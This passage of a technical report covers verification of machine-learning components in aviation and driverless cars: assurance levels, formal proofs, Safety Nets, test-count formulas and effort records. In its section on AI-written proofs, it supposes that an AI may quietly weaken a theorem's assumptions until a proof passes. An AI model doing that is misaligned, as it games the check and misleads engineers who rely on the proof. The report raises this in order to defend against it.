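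The monitor measures how closely two boxes agree on location by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means the boxes are identical. Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, two boxes of the same size can count as agreeing on location while sharing only 48% of each box's area.

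This threshold was chosen for availability, so it is weak evidence of safety. To judge safety, the team would need to know how often both networks are wrong but still agree at 0.32. A loose threshold may be acceptable for reading a sign, because the sign's meaning matters more than its exact position. For the runway finder, the same threshold could allow a region that lies mostly on grass.

### Who does the checking

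Dmitriev and colleagues made their two networks more independent than most teams would. The networks have different architectures and use different programming languages and training software. Different people developed them, using images from two different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware and separate verifiers. The team argues that each network therefore needs only level D assurance, even though the whole system needs level C. EASA's March 2024 paper would not currently allow that reduction, because it bars lower levels for items inside an AI component.

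The two networks could still fail together because both sets of images are simulated and follow the same data requirements, which name three airports. For example, signs at a fourth airport might look different, or real rain on a lens might not look like simulated rain. Using separate teams doesn't remove errors in the requirements that both teams follow.

A plan should therefore state what each checker is independent of. For the runway labels, a second labeller who can see the first person's boxes will probably agree with most of them, so it is better for the second labeller to mark a sample without seeing them. The two judgements are then independent of each other, although both people still use the same labelling rules.

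### What record to keep

A good record lets someone who wasn't there repeat the check and reach the same verdict. For a test of the runway finder, it must include the versions of the model, test images and software; the pass criterion and its approval date; and every result, including failures the team later discounted.

Ordinary version-control tools handle large numbers of image files poorly, so Dmitriev and colleagues kept the images on a separate server and stored a short text reference to each version alongside the code. They also tagged each data file with the requirements it serves, so an engineer can look up the images for "snowy weather" or check why a particular image was included.

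A team that needs more rigorous records can still design and check its work in short, repeated cycles. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compared an aerospace project run this way with one that followed the traditional sequence, with all design first and all checking last. The project with short cycles had independent testing and documentation teams and met the objectives for the highest assurance level with 76% less effort per requirement, although repeating checks in each cycle added V&V work. Because the study compared only two projects, other differences between them could explain much of the gain.

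### How standards raise rigour by level

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, demands more at higher levels partly by adding objectives. Umer counts 71 at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Most of the increase, 36 objectives, comes between D and C. Only nine more are added between C and A, where much of the extra rigour comes from independence and stricter code coverage. A certification plan should take the counts from the standard's own tables.

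Suppose a line of code in the runway finder raises a warning if an image is too dark or too blurred. The coverage rules require different tests of that line:

| Level | What the tests must do | Images that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| D | No code coverage required | – |
| C | Run every statement | A dark one |
| B | Also make every decision go both ways | A dark one and a good one |
| A | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | A dark one, a blurred one and a good one |

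If a typing error stopped the code from ever recognising blur, only the level A images would reveal it. Like branch coverage, the stricter rule is useful mainly for the conventional software around the network.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning component can meet the existing standard at level D, because only a limited set of objectives applies there. The sign classifier is an attempt to extend the same approach to level C.

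EASA's objectives for machine learning also vary by level, and some are at the developer's discretion at lower levels. A team has to look up each objective in EASA's table. It should check the published layout before dropping an objective, because the table's small symbols disappear when it is copied as text.

Objective LM-04, for example, asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a guaranteed limit on the generalisation gap between training and operation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA accepts that the limits from statistical theory are often too loose for large networks. A guarantee that the error rate will stay below 140%, for instance, is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a limit worked out in advance and one for a limit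 verified afterwards, so a team that relies on LM-04 would need to check both.

None of EASA's sixteen learning objectives sets a numerical pass mark. Under LM-02, the developer states the acceptable levels of robustness and stability and the expected performance on each data set. Verification could therefore be fully independent and still use a criterion that was too easy. A regulator reviewing the plan should spend at least as much time on these criteria as on who does the checking.

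### Proving something about a network

A formal proof about a neural network usually works by calculating limits on its output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They might describe the distance and speed of another aircraft. The network has two internal units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

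y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

Suppose a positive y means "turn away" and a negative y means "turn towards". Engineers want to prove that y is always positive.

The first step is to work out the range of each unit. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible y therefore seems to be 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the property being checked.

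But y never gets that low. For h₁ to be 0, both inputs must be 0, while for h₂ to be 1, x₁ must be 1. The calculation combined two worst cases that can't happen together. Engineers can tighten it by splitting the range of x₁ in half:

| Range of x₁ | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Lower limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The limit is now positive in both halves, so the network always advises turning away. Two short calculations have established this for infinitely many inputs. A thousand tests would all have given positive results too, since the true minimum is 0.6, but they could not have ruled out an exception between the tested points.

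Splitting can produce too many pieces to check. Cutting each of five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable, but halving each pixel's range in a small image of 10,000 pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Engineers can instead split by whether each unit's output is zero or positive, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good tools rule out most of these early, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

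Christensen and colleagues describe the state of verification for collision avoidance, the most studied case in aviation. The tool Reluplex proved ten properties of some early, small networks. Newer methods handle larger ones, but no existing tool both scales well and always reaches an answer. A fast tool may return "unknown" for a true property, as the first calculation above did.

The choice of properties is a harder limit to overcome for the runway finder. Engineers can write a formula for "never advises a turn towards the other aircraft" when the inputs are distances and directions, but no one has a formula over pixels for "this image contains a runway". For images, engineers can prove only narrower properties, such as the brightness property in the first table, and only for one image at a time. Ten thousand such proofs would cover only those 10,000 images and images very similar to them.

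Rounding is another gap, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the aircraft's computer rounds every result. Rounding is unlikely to matter if the proved margin is 0.1, but it could reverse the advice if the margin is 0.0000001.

### Safety Nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues reported a method that avoids these limits for some systems by checking every case. It suits collision-avoidance systems that already have a complete table of right answers. For ACAS X, the next generation of these systems, the full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version thinned by a factor of about 180 needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer may have 512 MB.

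The developers compress the table by training a network to reproduce it. They then run the network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a separate correction table. In flight, the system looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net.

They built two. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, also known as VerticalCAS, advises them to climb or descend.

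| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the full table | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The developers used the same data for training, validation and testing. The network only has to memorise a finite table, so there are no unseen cases to hold back. Reusing data this way would invalidate the evidence for the runway finder. Christensen and colleagues argue that memorising a finite table satisfies several EASA objectives automatically. For LM-04, they put the generalisation gap at exactly zero. They say even a poor network would pass, because the correction table would simply be larger.

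The guarantee holds only at the entries in the table. Real encounters fall between them, and the Safety Net rounds each one to the nearest entry. In HCAS, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, and the longest distances are 8,000 feet apart. The original systems instead blend the values of neighbouring entries, so a Safety Net may give different advice from the system it replaces. Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier Safety Net, but only for encounters with no time left and with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

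The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks. The 4 GiB figure belongs to the thinned-out ACAS X table, and these two demonstrators leave out much of what ACAS X has to handle. Each entry needs only one piece of advice, so a plain list with one byte per entry would hold all of HCAS in about 2 MiB and all of VCAS in about 35 MiB. Each list would take less memory than the corresponding Safety Net uses and make no errors. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage could shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB. They also warn that the sizes don't represent a production system, whose turning component alone might have 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 for each network here. They haven't built a network for a table of that size, though one may well be worthwhile.

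The runway finder can't use a Safety Net because even at 100 by 100 pixels there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images, and there is no table of right answers for them.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs about software used to take specialists so long to write that few projects attempted them. AI systems can now do much of the writing, in a language such as Lean, where a small program checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. The team therefore doesn't need to trust the AI or even follow its argument. The checker also provides a kind of independence that is hard to get from a person reading thousands of lines of AI-written reasoning.

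This makes proof practical for more of a system. The conventional software around a network should benefit first, because it is short and its requirements are fairly precise. A team could prove, for example, that a Safety Net never queries the network for an entry in the correction table, or that the runway finder always hands over control when its confidence drops below the limit. Until recently, the team might have reserved such proofs for one or two functions at level A. Reducing the effort of proof helps less with large networks, where the number of cases is the main obstacle, although an AI may find a better way to divide them.

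Someone still has to write down what to prove, and can get it wrong. Suppose the theorem is that the network never advises a turn towards another aircraft that is less than 3,000 feet but more than 1,000 metres away. No aircraft meets both conditions, because 1,000 metres is about 3,281 feet. The theorem is therefore true of every network, including one that always advises turning towards the other aircraft, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

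A specialist who struggled with that proof for a month would probably have noticed. An AI may finish it in minutes, and if the first attempt fails, it may add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until the proof goes through. So as proofs become easier to produce, more of the checking effort should go to the specification.

The specification should be checked too. Someone who didn't write it should read the theorem and every definition it depends on, which together are usually far shorter than the proof. The team should also produce at least one realistic encounter that meets all the assumptions, which would have exposed the mixed units immediately. It also helps to plant a fault, such as a network that always turns left, and see whether the theorem can still be proved. If it can, the theorem is too weak.

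Even a sensible specification can be wrong about the world. A Safety Net reproduces its table faithfully, so if the table contains a bad manoeuvre for some situation, the Safety Net will output it too. Finding such errors takes simulation, flight trials and people who understand how pilots respond.

### Two scales for the strength of evidence

Strong evidence about a model can therefore be weak evidence about its use. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, September 2026) distinguishes internal from external validity in its hierarchy of verification evidence. Internal validity is the extent to which a model's behaviour comes from its intended design rather than a confounding factor, such as snow in the background of the bear photographs. External validity is the extent to which its performance carries over to real conditions.

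| Level | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores on a particular data set | Simulation and synthetic data |
| 2 | Checks that data, model and aims agree across the lifecycle | Standard public benchmarks |
| 3 | Formal proof and analysis of structure | Trials in realistic conditions |
| 4 | Combined evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | Tests that link the model's inner workings to real results |
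| 5 | – | Continuous monitoring in service |

The same method can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Maghool and Ceravolo place long-term studies of a deployed system at level 5 for external validity and level 2 for internal validity, because watching a system for years shows how it performs but not necessarily why. They place experiments with a control group at level 4 for internal validity and level 1 or 2 for external validity.

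The hierarchy is a first attempt, and its main subject is bias. Maghool and Ceravolo don't test whether evidence at higher levels finds more faults, and they mention a fifth internal level that their table doesn't define. The internal scale also mixes scope with rigour. Level 2 covers more of the lifecycle, level 3 adds formality and level 4 adds more properties, so a proof of one trivial property would outrank a careful check of the whole lifecycle. The levels also rank methods by type, regardless of how well they are carried out, so a poorly run flight trial would outrank an excellent simulation.

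Keeping separate internal and external scales is the most useful part. A runway finder with proofs of robustness and a million simulated approaches would be at level 3 internally and level 1 externally. More proofs or another million simulated approaches would not raise the external level. A month of trials at real airports could raise it to level 3, with a pilot landing the aircraft while the runway finder only records its answers.

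## Calculating how many tests or samples are needed

Once a team has chosen its techniques and pass criteria, it has to decide how many tests to run. For pass/fail checks, a short formula gives the minimum number.

### The failure-free formula

Suppose the runway finder reports a dangerously wrong position on a fraction *p* of approaches. If the approaches are independent, the chance that it completes *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants this chance to be small, so that a bad system would rarely pass. For confidence C, it can be at most 1 − C:

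(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, the team needs 2,995 approaches without a failure, or about 300 days of testing at ten approaches a day. To get this number, the team divides ln(0.05), which is −2.9957, by ln(0.999), which is −0.0010005, and rounds the result, 2,994.2, up to the next whole number.

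| Claimed limit on failures | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed, n, is roughly 3/p, where p is the limit on the failure rate. Making that limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

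The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would pass at most 5% of the time. This is different from the probability that this runway finder is good enough, which also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people base decisions on both kinds of confidence, even though they mean very different things.

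A system that is better than the claim requires can still fail the test. A runway finder that fails on average once in 2,000 approaches has half the failure rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To be likely to pass, a system must fail much less often than the claim allows.

If the plan allows one failure, the team has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

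(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

For the same claim, n rises from 2,995 to 4,742. Allowing two failures raises it to about 6,300.

The team should choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose it allows none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,742 approaches. A system that fails once in 1,000 approaches now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the team repairs the fault instead, the system has changed and the team has to restart the count.

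### Sampling labels and other artefacts

The same formula works for artefacts. If a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen runway labels and finds no errors, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. The size of the data set hardly matters unless the set is small. The reviewer would still need to check 59 labels from a set of 100,000, but only 45 from a set of 100.

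An error rate just under 5% may still be too high, since 5% of 100,000 labels is 5,000 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires checking 2,995 labels and finding no errors. If a reviewer claims to have examined the whole set but looked at only 50 images and found no errors, the formula shows that the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every wrong label in the sample. If the reviewer notices only a share *r* of them, *pr* replaces *p* in the formula. A reviewer who notices 80% of wrong labels has to check 74 labels to support the 5% claim, and one who notices 40% has to check 149. The sample also has to be random, because the first 59 labels in a folder may all come from one airport and one labeller.

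### How the assumptions fail

For system tests, the formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the mix of test conditions matches the mix in operation, that the pass criterion catches every failure, and that the system stays the same. Any of these assumptions can fail if the testing is too narrow in scope or not rigorous enough.

The assumption of independence fails most obviously with video. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames last 100 seconds, so a team that counted each frame as a test could reach its target during a single approach. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a run may be more likely to fail if the previous run failed. Suppose the runway finder fails on 0.1% of runs overall, but a failure is followed by another failure 90% of the time. Failures then come in bursts of about ten, so bursts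 are ten times rarer than separate failures would be. In such a model, the team needs about 29,900 clean runs instead of 2,995.

Test results apply only to the mix of conditions tested. Suppose 5% of real approaches are in fog and the team tests only in clear weather. Its 2,995 passes are no evidence about fog, and if the system always fails in fog, the true failure rate is at least 5%, fifty times the claimed limit. If the tests matched the real mix, about 150 would be in fog, and passing all of them would support only a claim of under 2% failures in fog. To claim under 1% in fog, or in any other single coverage cell, the team needs 299 tests in that cell with no failures.

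A weak pass criterion increases the number of passes needed, just as a careless reviewer does. If only half of the dangerous positions fail the criterion, the team needs 5,990 passes instead of 2,995.

Sometimes nobody can tell directly whether the system was right. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can override a driverless car's planned action. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened, and their answer depends on how they model other road users.

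The last assumption fails when a team retrains the network partway through a test campaign. If half of the 2,995 passes belong to an older version, the new version has about 1,500, which supports a limit of 0.2%. The older passes count as evidence for the new version only if the team can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

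The failure-free operating time needed to show a failure rate of at most λ per hour with confidence C is T = −ln(1 − C)/λ. Civil aviation has a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for an individual function. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or some 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years.

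In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

They also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years because the later faults are so rare.

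The other shortcut was to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real time. Someone or something also has to check each answer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a broader range of evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that testing, extrapolation, redundancy and good engineering practice each provided limited evidence. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what was required.

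Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, respond that such tests still leave doubt about whether the test equipment and the pass criterion are correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others have attributed to them. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do.

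Software may be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) starts from a failure rate that testing might plausibly demonstrate, one per 10,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner had a catastrophic failure that often, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes. Aircraft software is evidently far more reliable than testing alone can establish, but people learned this only after it was in service.

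A team can learn more from each test by concentrating on the conditions where failures are likely. If 5% of approaches are in fog, the team can run half its tests in fog and give each of those results less weight in the total. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) instead combines mathematical analysis of parts of the input space with random sampling elsewhere. This works best when failures are rare but concentrated in particular regions. Neither method helps with a condition that nobody has thought of.

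### Miles without a death

Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, but it is still hard to demonstrate by testing. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the failure-free formula to that rate:

n = 2.9957 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driverless cars would have to cover this distance without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers by this measure. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to do so. After one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

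Demonstrating a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take even more driving, about 5 billion miles according to the same study, as reported by Zhao and colleagues. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

### Adding prior evidence

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its developer has simulation results, design reviews and perhaps a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road miles, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify such a prior, and when the tests contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior chosen.

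Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no car's failure rate could realistically fall. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits these statements and gives the least favourable answer. With no failures, the worst case is that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the claimed limit p. Clean miles are then least able to tell the two apart. The number needed is approximately:

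n ≈ ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues worked through an example in which the goal was a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and the claim was only that the system matched the human rate. They published the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
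|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road testing to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as one. The mathematics is sound, but the assessor has to justify the initial 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this prior confidence on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but there are few such records for large neural networks.

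A fatality would be very surprising if the car met its goal, so even one greatly weakens the prior belief that had made the earlier requirement so low. After one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of no more than about 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles, even with 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles.

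The method can also be used to calculate how many miles a software update must be driven. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, partly because the assessor's strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

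Salako and Muhammad found that failure counts that don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. For example, an assessor needs to know whether a monitor's one recorded failure was braking unnecessarily or missing a pedestrian.

### Redundancy and repair

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. A team can demonstrate a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours with about 300,000 failure-free hours, or roughly four months on 100 copies. If an accident required two such systems to fail in the same hour, and they failed independently, the combined rate would be one per 10 billion hours.

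Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish by experiment that the failures are independent. The team would have to test for joint failures, which are as rare as the event it was trying to avoid testing for. Bishop cites studies of separately designed software in which redundancy reduced failures by no more than a factor of 100. Human intervention under stress may add another factor of ten. Together, these would turn one failure per 10,000 hours into one accident per 10 million hours, which is still 100 times worse than the aviation target.

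Bloomfield and Rushby (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024) agree that adding a second, separately developed system probably makes the whole much safer, but say the gain is very hard to quantify. They see a role for guards, simpler components that check the main system's output while it runs, as the satellite-navigation check does for the runway finder. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, so a guard may be simple enough to verify thoroughly.

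Bishop proposes counting the effect of repairs. If each dangerous failure has a 10% chance of leading to a successful fix, a single fault will cause ten failures on average before it disappears. If one dangerous failure in 1,000 causes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. This assumes the operator grounds the fleet after each failure until the attempted repair is finished. A three-month delay in repairs roughly doubles the expected number of accidents.

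The example assumes that the software has one dangerous fault and that repairs introduce no new ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for a neural network, which the team repairs by retraining. Bishop also acknowledges that early users may face more risk than later ones. Deploying in stages limits this risk. Salako and Muhammad cite later work in which the results of safe operation determine how far the next stage can go.

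### What Waymo's miles show

Another way to deal with rare failures is to measure more common events. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes comparisons of its crash record with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated ten years earlier.

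The published rates and differences imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Death | Not reported separately | About 3 | – |

(The last figure applies the 2013 national fatality rate, which counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways, so it is only a rough guide.)

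The injury data are already conclusive for the areas and roads they cover. Waymo's count of three serious crashes could be low by luck, but the upper end of a 95% interval around it is about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The benchmark for all injuries is adjusted for crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82% with it.

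Injury crashes are also common enough to show where the improvement is smaller. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Collecting enough fatal crashes for a similar breakdown would take a very long time.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. At the human rate, only about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the fatality rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise the limit to 1.75. A fleet with a fifth of the human fatality rate would still have a 45% chance of failing the test, because it would have that chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

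The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't prove that the fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate either. Serious crashes include fatal ones, and if all three of the crashes had been fatal, the rate would be close to the human one. This is unlikely, but ruling it out takes either more miles or an argument that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. Waymo argues that this is so because its cars don't speed and have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted. It also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its cars avoided every crash when they replaced the driver who started it and 82% when they replaced the other driver. These results support the argument, but they depend on how accurate the simulator is.

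The formula's other assumptions also matter here. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also pools results from many software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The total therefore describes the service as it has run so far, and a new release or a snowy city needs separate evidence.

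Counting a more common event in place of a rare one is useful only if both have the same causes. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. Disengagements are frequent and easy to count, but the number can fall just because drivers trust the car more. For the runway finder, position errors of a few metres would be a poor substitute for landings on a taxiway, since they may come from image blur instead of the network mistaking a taxiway for the runway. A better measure would be the number of approaches on which the network rated a taxiway almost as likely as the runway, and these might be common enough to count within a year.

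## Recording and comparing the effort, with a worked plan

The records must allow someone to repeat a check and an outsider to judge the effort as a whole, perhaps years later and in comparison with another system. For that judgment, the outsider needs to know what the team examined, how it did so, and what it did not examine, as well as the hours worked and defects found.

### What a record contains

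A useful record has an entry for each artefact. Suppose the runway finder's data set has 100,000 labels, and the team wants to claim that fewer than 1% are wrong. The plan has a second labeller check 628 randomly chosen labels and allows two errors, which supports the claim with 95% confidence. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Artefact | Runway labels, version 4 |
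| Technique and criterion | Second labeller marks each runway afresh; a label is wrong if its edge is more than five pixels out |
| Coverage | 628 of 100,000 labels, from all 14 airports |
| Independence | Different company, cannot see the first labels, same labelling rules |
| Hours | 21 |
| Defects found | Two, both labels that include the paved shoulder |
| Gaps left open | No snow-covered runways at night in the sample |

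The check took 21 hours of effort, produced evidence supporting the 1% limit, and found two defects, both bad labels. Effort, evidence and defects can vary independently. With a slow labelling tool, the same check might take 40 hours and produce no more evidence. If the second labeller had found no errors, the evidence would have been stronger, supporting a limit of 0.5%, but a manager who judged the check by its defect count would have rated it worse.

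NASA has its analysts write task reports and anomaly reports, confirm that each result has evidence behind it, and track every issue until it is closed. Issues in the two most severe classes get an extra internal review before they go to the project. When a project ends, NASA also collects the final effort data to help estimate the work on later projects. Hours suit that purpose because they measure how much work a check took.

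### The measures in IEEE 1012

An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 describes three kinds of measures, all based on counts of anomalies (roughly, suspected defects). Suppose a V&V team reviews 120 requirements for the runway finder and finds 18 anomalies in them, 12 during the requirements stage and six later. Developers and test pilots find another 12.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
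| Anomaly density | Anomalies found by V&V ÷ items reviewed | 18 ÷ 120 = 0.15 per requirement |
| Effectiveness | Anomalies found by V&V ÷ anomalies found by all sources | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
| Efficiency | Anomalies V&V found in the stage they belong to ÷ anomalies V&V found in all stages | 12 ÷ 18 = 67% |

"Efficiency" here has nothing to do with hours. It measures how early the team finds problems, because late repairs cost more.

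None of the three is simple to interpret. A low density may mean that the requirements are good or that the checking is poor. High effectiveness may mean that the V&V team is skilled or that careless developers left many problems to find. IEEE advises looking at trends and at other measures of the project before drawing conclusions, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality and coverage of V&V tasks.

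Another weakness of effectiveness is that it counts only anomalies that somebody has found. If nobody except the V&V team looks, the team's effectiveness is 100%. Each later discovery by someone else lowers the figure, so the team should record the date with it. The annex covers only requirements, design, code and tests, so a machine-learning team should add a density for its data. In the label check, that density would be 2 ÷ 628, or 0.3%.

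### An illustrative plan for 40 artefacts

The plan below is invented. It covers the neural network that detects runways, at aviation's level D and at the more demanding level C. Each of its 40 artefacts gets a grade for rigour:

- 0: not examined
- 1: informal review
- 2: documented check against criteria
- 3: systematic test with measured coverage
- 4: formal proof

The grades do not come from EASA, and a real project would have to set them from its own objectives. Each arrow goes from the grade at level D to the grade at level C.

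| Stage | Artefacts and grades |
|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements 2→2; hazard list 2→2; derived requirements 1→2; interface description 1→2; learning plan 1→1 |
| Operational design domain | Intended use 2→2; parameter list 2→2; parameter ranges 1→2; distributions 0→2; dependencies 0→2 |
| Data | Labelling rules 2→2; runway labels 2→3; cleaning script 1→3; deleted images 0→2; test set 3→3 |
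| Training | Training code 1→2; settings record 1→1; training software 0→1; supplier's pretrained model 0→0; training curves 1→1 |
| Trained model | Trained network 3→3; model description 1→2; confidence scores 2→3; error analysis 1→2; scoring script 1→3 |
| Conversion | Conversion tool 0→2; conversion settings 1→2; inference model 3→3; mathematical libraries 0→1; comparison report 2→2 |
| Integration | Image-quality check 3→4; handover rule 3→4; component on its target hardware 3→3; camera interface 2→3; timing 2→3 |
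| Operation | Alert thresholds 2→3; data recorder 1→2; crew procedures 2→2; monitoring plan 1→2; update procedure 0→2 |

Counting the artefacts at each grade gives a shorter comparison:

| Grade | Level D | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of grades | 56 | 88 |

Moving to level C widens the scope by seven artefacts and increases the rigour for 18 that the team would have examined anyway. Artefact coverage rises from 80% to 98%. The supplier's pretrained model stays at 0 because the supplier won't release what the team needs, and the team has to record it as an open gap.

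Both proofs cover conventional software, namely the code that rejects unusable images and the rule for handing control back to the pilot. Proofs about the network itself are much narrower. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) used formal verification to measure how noise, brightness and contrast affect a network that recognises objects on runways. The team could add such proofs at level C, but the trained network would still have grade 3 because they don't establish whether the network finds runways.

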